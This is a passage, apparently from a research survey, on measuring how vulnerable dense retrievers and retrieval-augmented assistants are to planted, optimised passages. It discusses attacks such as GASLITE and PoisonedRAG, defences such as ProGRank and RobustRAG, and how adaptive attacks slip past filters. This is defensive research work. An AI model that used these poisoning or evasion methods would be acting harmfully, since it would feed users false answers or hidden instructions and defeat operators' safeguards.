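The left side counts the sets with at least two bad fragments. Five fragments form 10 possible sets of three. If two fragments are bad, the count is 3 of the 10 sets, so the condition holds. If three are bad, the count is 7 and the condition fails.

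This argument assumes that a set with a single bad fragment can't get the document retrieved, and that most of the document is free of optimised text. Their experiments fit the second assumption because the attacker adds optimised text to an existing, irrelevant document. But an attacker who writes the whole passage doesn't have to leave any fragment clean. GASLITE's trigger takes up most of its passage, and if it reached into four of the five fragments, all ten sets would count as bad. The attack might still fail, because the optimiser built the trigger to work as a whole, but the condition would no longer offer any protection.

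An adaptive attacker could optimise the averaged vectors directly. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that this would require embeddings with unusually large lengths, which they consider hard to achieve and easy to detect. Ben-Tov and Sharif achieved such lengths on Contriever, one of the four retrievers in the RAGPart tests. Detecting them requires the length filter discussed above, and the same doubts about its robustness apply.

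RAGMask looks for passages whose ranking depends on a few tokens. It retrieves more passages than the system needs, hides a short stretch of each passage at a time, and recomputes the similarity to the query. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then reranks the shortened passages. A trigger whose effect is spread evenly over 100 tokens could be hard for this method to detect, because each short stretch would contribute little to the similarity. The spread-out version of HotFlip partly tests this, though its optimiser did not account for the masking.

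On Natural Questions and FiQA, both defences reduced the success of all four attacks. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, and RAGMask did less harm to ordinary search. All four attacks target known queries, so none was a concept attack. AdvRAGgen was meant as a stress test, but its training rewards high similarity to the query, preserved meaning and little copying, and doesn't account for either defence. The HotFlip attacks were also weak because Pathmanathan and colleagues limited them to 30 rounds and 30 candidate tokens to save computing time. They acknowledge that this produced very low success rates, and they also report a smaller test with more rounds.

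They also point out that neither defence can stop a passage that is relevant to the query but false. For the query "What is the capital of France?", a sentence that gives the answer as Berlin is relevant, and a retriever cannot detect that it is false.

### Testing whether a high score is stable

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, start from the idea that an optimised passage owes its high score to a few sensitive features. Their defence disturbs each pair of query and passage about 20 times, by dropping random tokens or switching off random parts of the retriever. Each time, it computes the gradient $g_r$ of the similarity score with respect to the parameters of one small layer. If the gradients from the $R$ runs agree, the score is stable:

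$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\big\|\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\big\|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \|g_r\|^2}}.$$

For two gradients of equal length, Rep is 1 if they point the same way, about 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite. ProGRank computes one penalty for low agreement and another for runs far from the average, then subtracts a weighted sum of the two from the passage's similarity score.

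ProGRank's weight is meant to concentrate the penalty on high-scoring passages. It is $1/(1+e^{-(s-\mu)})$, where $s$ is the passage's cosine similarity and $\mu$ is a value near the top of the score range. Cosine similarities differ so little that the weight barely changes, from 0.48 for a passage 0.1 below $\mu$ to 0.52 for one 0.1 above. ProGRank therefore seems to penalise high-scoring and low-scoring passages almost equally.

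Yin and colleagues tested LIAR-RAG, Joint-GCG and *PoisonedRAG* with HotFlip, all on known queries. For each of the 100 queries per dataset, they added the planted passages to a separate pool of 50 genuine ones. They also tested attacks designed to evade ProGRank. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the attacker's answer and not the correct one, averaged over attacks, retrievers and language models.

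| Dataset | No defence | ProGRank | ProGRank, evasive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 88.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Natural Questions | 67.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| MS MARCO | 79.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 |

(The separate rates for MS MARCO with ProGRank are 0%, 1.1% and 0%, which average to 0.4%, so the 3.3% may be an error.)

The ProGRank tests are better evidence than the RAGPart tests because some of the attackers knew the defence. How much better depends on how strong the evasive attacks were, and the published results give their success rates only with ProGRank switched on. If the same passages would also have failed against an undefended system, for example because evasion had spoiled their ranking, the low rates would reflect a weak attack. This is a concern because GASLITE lost most of its success when its passages were made to evade the length filter.

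Without an attack, the defence lowered answer quality from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA and from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO, but raised it from 0.175 to 0.225 on Natural Questions. Each query took almost five seconds. Yin and colleagues did not test a concept attack, so it is unknown whether a passage fitted to the centroid of many queries shows the same instability as one fitted to a single query.

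### Training a model on attacks

A model can also learn from examples to recognise planted text. In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks against the model during training and teaches it to withstand them. Kumar and Sahaym took a simpler approach, training their own scorer on a fixed set of attack passages.

The scorer had learned to flag short passages, a rule that held in its training examples. When the medical passages were padded with scrambled words, it counted their normal length as evidence that they were genuine. Retraining without the length feature cut the miss rate on those passages from 98.8% to 2.6%, but the retrained scorer could still use the copied question. When the copied question was also removed, every version of the scorer missed at least 99% of the planted passages that the retriever returned. Removing both cues also weakened the attack, since the retriever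 returned only 18% of the planted passages.

Kumar and Sahaym also built an adaptive attack on the scorer for Natural Questions. The attacker could learn only whether the filter admitted a document, and had up to 500 attempts per document. It got 97.7% of its documents past the filter. They tested the same documents against the other defences, but those results are lower bounds on what an attack tuned to each defence could achieve.

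Full adversarial training might avoid some of these shortcuts, because the attacks change as the model learns. But the model could still learn to resist only the kind of attacks that one optimiser produces. A convincing test would attack the trained model with a method that wasn't used in training.

### Guarantees that depend on a count

A certified defence comes with a proof of a limit on what any attacker can do, including one who knows the defence, so evaluators don't have to search for a stronger attack. RobustRAG, for example, has the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so a planted passage can't influence how the model reads the genuine ones.

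The simplest version of such a proof uses a majority vote. Suppose that the genuine passages give $c$ votes to the correct answer and at most $w$ votes to any one wrong answer. An attacker with $m$ passages among the results controls $m$ votes and can do no worse than give them all to the leading wrong answer. The correct answer wins whenever

$$c > w + m.$$

This inequality holds however the attacker wrote the passages, as long as no more than $m$ of them reach the language model. It therefore covers GASLITE, copied questions and attacks not yet invented.

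If four genuine passages support the correct answer and none supports a wrong one, the proof covers up to three planted passages. If only one genuine passage contains the answer, the proof covers none. On Natural Questions, testers have marked an average of only 1.2 documents per query as relevant. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that RobustRAG needs the retriever to find many relevant passages, each sufficient to answer the question alone. RobustRAG also has to run the language model separately on every passage.

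Each planted passage weakens the guarantee by adding a vote for the attacker, and it may also push a genuine passage out of the results. Kumar and Sahaym used Contriever's top five results for each of the 100 *PoisonedRAG* questions. On average, 4.79 of the five were planted, and for 86 questions all five were, leaving no genuine passage to vote. When the planted passages did not include the copied question, the average was 2.40, and all five were planted for 14 questions.

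Success at $k$ doesn't measure this, since it counts a query as lost as soon as one planted passage appears. For a defence that tolerates $m$ planted passages, the relevant quantity is

$$\Pr_{q\sim D}\big[\,|A \cap \text{Top-}k(q \mid P\cup A, R)| > m\,\big].$$

Ben-Tov and Sharif's concept attack spreads its ten passages over different groups of queries, so this probability may be much lower than the success at 10. An attacker who knew about the vote could instead aim several passages at each group. If the defence tolerates two malicious passages, using three per group would raise the total from ten to thirty, which is still only about 0.0003% of MS MARCO.

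ReliabilityRAG uses a language model to find pairs of passages that contradict each other, then keeps the largest set with no contradictions. This set contains only the genuine passages if they agree with each other, contradict every planted passage, and are in the majority. In Kumar and Sahaym's test, up to half of the ten candidates were planted, all supporting the same false answer. Their re-implementation of the contradiction check missed 93.5% of the planted passages on Natural Questions and removed 45.8% of the genuine ones.

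A contradiction check would also miss a planted passage that contradicts no genuine one, such as an advertisement for an invented phone among real phone reviews. Voting wouldn't help a search engine either, because its users see the ranked passages directly.

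## How relaxed assumptions distort results, and how to measure the worst case

A robustness test makes a retriever look more vulnerable than it is if the simulated attacker gets help that a real one would lack, such as the exact wording of the query. It makes the retriever look safer than it is if the simulated attacker searches badly for an effective attack. One test can contain both errors, and they may partly cancel, so a plausible result isn't evidence that either error is small.

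Let $T$ be the threat model that matters to an operator, $T'$ the one that the tester simulates, and $m$ the measured success rate. With $V$ for worst-case success,

$$m - V(T) = \big[V(T') - V(T)\big] - \big[V(T') - m\big].$$

The first bracket is positive if the simulated attacker gets extra help. The second is how far the attack falls short of the worst case for its own threat model, so only sampling error can make it negative.

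E5 shows both at work. With one passage and a known query, Zhong and colleagues' attack reached the top ten for 35.3% of queries and GASLITE for 100%. With one passage and only the concept known, GASLITE reached 42.6%. If GASLITE's figures stand in for the two worst cases, knowing the query adds 57.4 points and the weaker search takes away 64.7. Someone who tested E5 with known queries and the older attack would therefore understate its vulnerability to a concept attack by about 7 points. The same test would be 51 points too low on Contriever and 88 points too high on MiniLM, so no fixed correction could repair it. (GASLITE's concept figures are themselves lower bounds, so the true errors may differ.)

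The table lists common choices and whether each raises or lowers the measured vulnerability, compared with an attacker who knows only the subject. Most of the evidence comes from Ben-Tov and Sharif. The figures for passages without a message come from Zhong and colleagues, those for extra correct answers from Zhang and colleagues, those for the filter from Kumar and Sahaym, and the transfer result from *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*.

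| Choice in the test | Measured vulnerability is | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the exact query | too high | E5, one passage: 100% for known queries, 43% for concepts |
| The attacker controls tokens, not text | too high | the older optimised attack does better when scored on its tokens |
| The attacker can read the collection | too high, apparently by little | choosing targets this way gained about 0.5 points on MiniLM |
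| The passage needs no message | too high | Contriever, one passage: 84% without a message, 12% with one |
| Few genuine passages answer the query | too high | false answers fell from 62% to 11% after adding correct passages |
| The optimiser is weak | too low | ten passages per concept: 16% instead of 61% |
| The attack ignores the defence | too low | an exact-match filter missed no copied questions, but 88% of passages without them |
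| The passages were built for another model | too low | under 1% success for every pair of retrievers |
| The test covers one retriever | too high or too low | indiscriminate attack: 94% on Contriever, median of 9.5% |

The direction of the distortion in the last row depends on the claim. If the claim is that no retriever in some class exceeds a given attack success rate, leaving models out can only make the class look safer. For a claim about a typical retriever, the rate measured on a single model can be too high or too low.

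Results for transferred passages also depend on which model the attacker starts from. Ben-Tov and Sharif built GASLITE passages for one retriever and planted them in collections searched by another. Most failed, but some worked between related models: the two Contriever models, the two MPNets, and E5 and Arctic, which was trained on top of E5. A tester who picks an unrelated substitute model may therefore miss a risk that a better-informed attacker would find.

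### Text that doesn't survive being written down

The fragments "se", "rc" and "itia" from the earlier example change because BERT's tokenizer splits a word from left to right, taking the longest fragment in its vocabulary at each point. The retriever then computes a vector for a passage that the search never scored. Suppose the threshold is 0.90, the original tokens had a similarity of 0.93, and the text scores 0.87 after retokenization. A test that scores the original tokens would count a success, but the real attack would fail.

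A token list $x$ is available to an ordinary attacker only if

$$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(x)) = x,$$

where decoding turns tokens into text and encoding turns text into tokens. These lists are a subset of all token lists, so the worst case for text can't be higher than the worst case for tokens. An attacker with real control over tokens would need access to the indexing software, and could probably insert a vector directly without writing a passage at all.

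The loss can be large enough to reverse a comparison between attacks. On E5 with known queries, the older optimised attack reached the top ten for 35% of queries, while copying the query did so for 59%. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute such results mainly to tokens that changed when written out. The ranks fit this explanation, since they are roughly what we would expect if some optimised passages survived intact and the rest were badly damaged. The optimised passages ranked first for 33% of queries and second to tenth for only 2%, while the copied queries ranked first for 27% and second to tenth for 31%.

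But the same attack reached 100% on MiniLM, which is also built on BERT, so changed tokens don't always ruin an attack. E5's similarity scores lie in a narrow range, so a small loss may matter more for E5.

The older attack also uses a special token as filler, the placeholder that stands for a hidden word during BERT's training. This placeholder makes up much of the trigger in one of the attack's Harry Potter passages. A carefully built system treats such a marker in a stranger's post as ordinary characters. Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't do this in their tests. This favours the older attack, since GASLITE avoids special and unprintable tokens altogether. When they scored the older attack directly on its tokens, it improved but still did worse than GASLITE did on text. GASLITE's results were the same on tokens and text.

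The remedy takes almost no extra work. A tester should save each passage as text, pass it through the system's own loading software, and score whatever reaches the index. This would also catch damage from steps unrelated to tokenization, such as the removal of odd characters.

### What reading the collection adds

By the reasoning behind the centroid objective, knowing the scores to beat should help an attacker, but the measured gains are small.

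Ben-Tov and Sharif compared several starting texts for GASLITE's search on E5. Average success was 54.0% when the search started from passages that annotators had marked as correct answers, and 54.8% when it started from text written by a small language model. Both figures varied by about 18 points between runs and concepts, so the comparison shows no sign of a large effect but could miss a moderate one. Access to the collection did help a weaker attack. The summaries of top search results described earlier had 18% success on Potter, compared with 5% for copied queries, but only 2% compared with 1% on mortgages. The optimiser did not have the real thresholds during its search in any of these tests.

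Among the 13 attacks in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, only *AgentPoison* assumes knowledge of the collection. It blocked the answers to 99% to 100% of its target queries on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. *BadRAG* and *Phantom*, which also target queries containing a trigger, blocked at most 35%. Knowledge of the collection may explain some of this gap, but *AgentPoison* also optimises the phrase that goes into the user's query, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

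Some attacks go further and rely on a genuine passage's ranking. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe one, *Neural Exec*, that is retrieved mainly because its text is inserted into the passage that annotators judged most relevant to the query. The attacker must be able to find and edit that passage. The result can be informative about the language model, but it reveals very little about the retriever.

### Counting passages

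Budgets in different papers are hard to compare because some count passages per question and others count them in total. *PoisonedRAG* plants five passages for each of 100 known questions, or 500 in total. A concept attack in Ben-Tov and Sharif's main test plants ten in total for all questions on a subject, however they are worded. Planting five passages for each of the 61 Potter queries in the sample would take 305 passages, which would still target only those 61 wordings.

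The planted passages' share of the collection, $f$, gives a different impression again. The last column of the table shows the chance, $1-(1-f)^{1000}$, that someone who inspects 1,000 randomly chosen passages will see at least one planted passage.

| Test | Planted passages | Genuine passages | Share | Chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* on Natural Questions | 500 | 2.68 million | 0.019% | 17% |
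| Kumar and Sahaym's medical collection | 500 | 21,000 | 2.3% | almost 100% |
| Concept attack on MS MARCO | 10 | 8.8 million | 0.00011% | 0.1% |

The first two tests have the same budget per question and the same total, yet their shares differ by a factor of more than 100. The share helps in judging whether an audit would notice the attack, but it is a poor measure of how hard the attack was, because a planted passage competes only with the genuine passages near its target queries. For example, adding a million passages about gardening would cut the share without making it any harder to get a planted passage retrieved for a Potter query.

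Passages also differ in how long they take to generate. A language model can write 500 *PoisonedRAG* passages quickly, while ten GASLITE passages take about nine hours on one GPU. A complete budget includes the total number of passages, the number of targets they cover and the computing time per passage.

### How precise the percentages are

Ten GASLITE passages reached the top ten for 81% of held-out Potter queries on E5. There were 62 such queries, so 81% is 50 of them. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent queries, the usual approximate 95% interval is

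$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which gives about 71% to 91%. Narrowing it to five points either way would take around 240 queries, about as many as the vaccine concept has in its held-out half.

The margin of error for an average over concepts should reflect how much success rates vary between concepts. Stella's average of 20% comes from eight concepts with success rates from 11% to 35%, so another eight could give a noticeably different average. If we treat the eight as a random sample of the subjects an attacker might choose, their standard deviation of 9.3 points gives an interval of about 12% to 28%. The formula above, applied to the roughly 1,250 held-out queries, would give a margin of only 2 points. Ben-Tov and Sharif picked the concepts by hand from nouns of medium frequency, not at random, so even the wider interval is probably too narrow.

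Comparing retrievers concept by concept can reveal a difference that is unclear from their separate averages. Qwen3's average of 43% has an interval of 29% to 57%, which overlaps a lot with the interval of 42% to 65% around GTE-ModernBERT's 53%. However, both retrievers faced the same eight concepts, so a tester can take the difference on each concept and average those. The mean difference is 10 points, with an interval of about 1 to 20, which is weak evidence that GTE-ModernBERT is more vulnerable.

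Kumar and Sahaym use this kind of pairing to compare defences. They draw 40 questions at random, with replacement, from their 40 test questions, and recompute the difference between two defences on the questions drawn. They repeat this 1,000 times and calculate the interval from the results. They keep all the passages and runs for a question together, because five planted passages about the same question tend to pass or fail together. Counting them as five independent results would make the test look more precise than it is.

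They also warn against using the spread between random seeds as a margin of error. In their tests, the results barely changed between seeds because the retrieved passages were 91% to 100% the same. This shows only that the software gives repeatable output on those 40 questions.

Even a correct confidence interval covers only sampling error. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports that HotFlip passages succeeded on 0% of MS MARCO queries against the GTE model. If a test on 7,000 queries finds no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/7,000, or 0.04%. That limit applies only to the passages tested, and testing more queries would not show what a better optimiser could find.

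### The worst concept or the average one

"Worst case" in the definition of $V_k$ refers to the attacker's choice of passages. It doesn't settle which queries to count. With a separate query distribution $D_c$ for each of $C$ concepts, a tester could report either

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} V_k(D_c) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{c} V_k(D_c).$$

The choice between the average and the maximum over concepts depends on whether the attacker can pick the subject. Someone who wants to damage a particular politician can't switch to Harry Potter because queries about Potter are easier to attack. If nobody knows in advance who the target will be, the average is a reasonable forecast of that attacker's success. Someone who wants hidden instructions to reach any user of an assistant can pick the easiest subject, so the maximum is the better measure. An operator who already knows which subjects are sensitive,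 such as the drugs in a medical database, should test those and needn't include unrelated subjects in an average.

Reporting the average or the worst concept can change how two models compare. On average, GTE-ModernBERT is 10 points more vulnerable than Qwen3. On the worst concept, Potter for both, the rates are 71% and 74%, a difference of two queries.

The measured maximum has two biases. Eight concepts are unlikely to include the most vulnerable subject among thousands, which makes the maximum too low. Random variation makes it too high. If all eight concepts had a true success rate of 50% and the tester used 60 queries for each, the highest of the eight results would average about 59%. To remove this upward bias, a tester can use half of the held-out queries to find the worst concept and report its success on the other half. The only way to reduce the downward bias is to test more concepts.

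An average can also weight concepts equally or by their number of queries. Stella's 20% weights them equally. Weighted by queries, it falls to 17%, because vaccine and iPhone have many queries and low success rates. The weighted figure is closer to the share of searches affected if attacks are spread across concepts in the same proportions as the queries. Publishing the rate for every concept lets readers calculate whichever average they need.

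### An evaluation procedure

Before running any attack, the tester should write down the attacker's goal, message, knowledge and budget, along with the value of $k$ and the list of concepts, so that no one can later switch to whichever combination gives the more striking number. The default attacker should submit text, have the retriever's weights, know the subject but not the wording, and have no access to the collection. The tester can then change one of these assumptions at a time in extra runs and report how much each change affects the results.

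Testers need to split the queries into three groups, one for building the passages, one for choosing settings, and one for the final score. A tester who scores five versions of an attack on the final queries and reports the best one has used those queries for tuning. Kumar and Sahaym split their questions 40/20/40 this way and used the middle group to set the defences' thresholds. Near-duplicate queries should go into the same group.

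The retrievers tested should include dot-product and cosine models, models with evenly spread and with crowded embedding spaces, and at least one model that wasn't trained on the test collection. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* advises reporting results separately for each dataset and each type of disturbance, since a single robustness score can hide a failure on one of them.

A fair comparison of optimisers requires equal computing time and a check that slow code doesn't handicap either one, such as counting the candidate texts each scores. With its usual settings, GASLITE scores up to about 256,000 candidates per passage (100 rounds, 20 positions, 128 tokens each). In the comparison described earlier, GCG scored almost the same number, with 512 candidates in each of slightly more than 500 steps. GASLITE's advantage therefore seems to come from trying better candidates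 rather than more of them.

Several random starts are also worth running on at least one concept. In the test that removed parts of GASLITE in turn, the standard deviation of attack success over five starts was 1.9 points for the full version, 5.0 without gradient averaging and 6.8 without the token check. A weaker optimiser therefore gives less repeatable results as well as lower ones. If two optimisers satisfy the threat model, the tester should keep the better result for each target, since each result is a valid lower bound on the worst case. An attacker can make the same choice without seeing the collection by comparing the passages' similarity to the centroid.

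The next step is to run the reference attack with the same queries and budget. If it does much better than the best optimiser, the measured rate shouldn't count as evidence of safety. If it does no better, the evaluator should examine the targets next, because grouping the queries differently could still let an attack succeed on more of them.

If a system has a defence, the tester has to adapt the attack to it and should run the adapted passages with the defence both on and off. The tester also needs to report the false-positive rate at the threshold the operator would use, measured on passages that weren't used to set that threshold. For example, the threshold for the DRS defence is meant to remove 1% of genuine passages, but in Kumar and Sahaym's tests it removed an average of 10.3% across four collections.

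A false-positive rate can also be estimated from very few passages. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released RAGDefender code on the top five results for 100 questions and found that it removed 23.8% of the genuine passages, with an interval of 5.9% to 42.9%. The interval is wide because nearly all the results were planted, leaving only about 21 genuine passages. With the copied question deleted, the results contained about 260 genuine passages, and the estimate became 24.6%, with an interval of 19.7% to 29.9%.

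The share of planted passages in a test is usually very different from the share in practice. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, between 9% and 75% of the candidates were planted. When planted passages are rare, as in the earlier example of a filter on MS MARCO, nearly everything a filter removes is genuine, even if its false-positive rate is only 1%. The same filter would look far more selective in a test where half of the candidates were planted.

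### What it costs

The main concept experiment uses ten passages for each of eight concepts on each of nine retrievers, or 720 passages in total. At up to 4,000 seconds per passage, that is 800 GPU-hours, a little over a month on the single consumer graphics card that Ben-Tov and Sharif used as their standard. GASLITE typically needs about 80% of the allowed time, so the total is nearer 640 hours. At the full 4,000 seconds per passage, attacking 50 known queries on each retriever would add 500 hours, and 100 indiscriminate passages on each would add 1,000. Adapting the concept attack to one defence takes roughly 90 hours per retriever.

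These times apply to models of about 110 million parameters. Scoring the same number of candidates on a retriever with 7 billion parameters would take far longer. Testers of large models therefore have a strong incentive to use weaker attacks, which make those models look safer.

Much of this compute is unnecessary if the aim is only to rank retrievers. Using one passage per concept instead of ten reduces it to 80 GPU-hours and ranks Ben-Tov and Sharif's nine retrievers in the same order. The reference attack takes even less compute, because it needs only the query vectors and an ordinary search of the index. Its success on queries of every kind ranks the nine retrievers in almost the same order as GASLITE's concept attack with ten passages (rank correlation 0.98). It could give misleading results for a dot-product retriever on which real passages have unusually long vectors, so testing those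 models also requires at least a few optimised passages.

For known queries, the tester can start by copying the query into the passage, which takes no optimisation. On Qwen3 this put the passage in the top ten every time, so optimisation couldn't have raised that score. Where optimisation is needed, the program can stop as soon as the passage ranks first. Testing a single concept is enough to compare optimisers during development, but not to estimate how vulnerable a retriever is.

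A claim that a retriever or a defence is safe needs more than a low-compute estimate, because it depends on the size of the success rate and on the attacker having made a serious effort. Testing more concepts is then a better use of compute than testing more queries. If success varies between concepts as much as it does on Stella, estimating the average to within four points would take about 23 concepts. An operator could use the reference attack to reduce nine candidates to three, then run the full attack with ten passages on 23 concepts for each. That would take about 770 GPU-hours, slightly less than the original grid.
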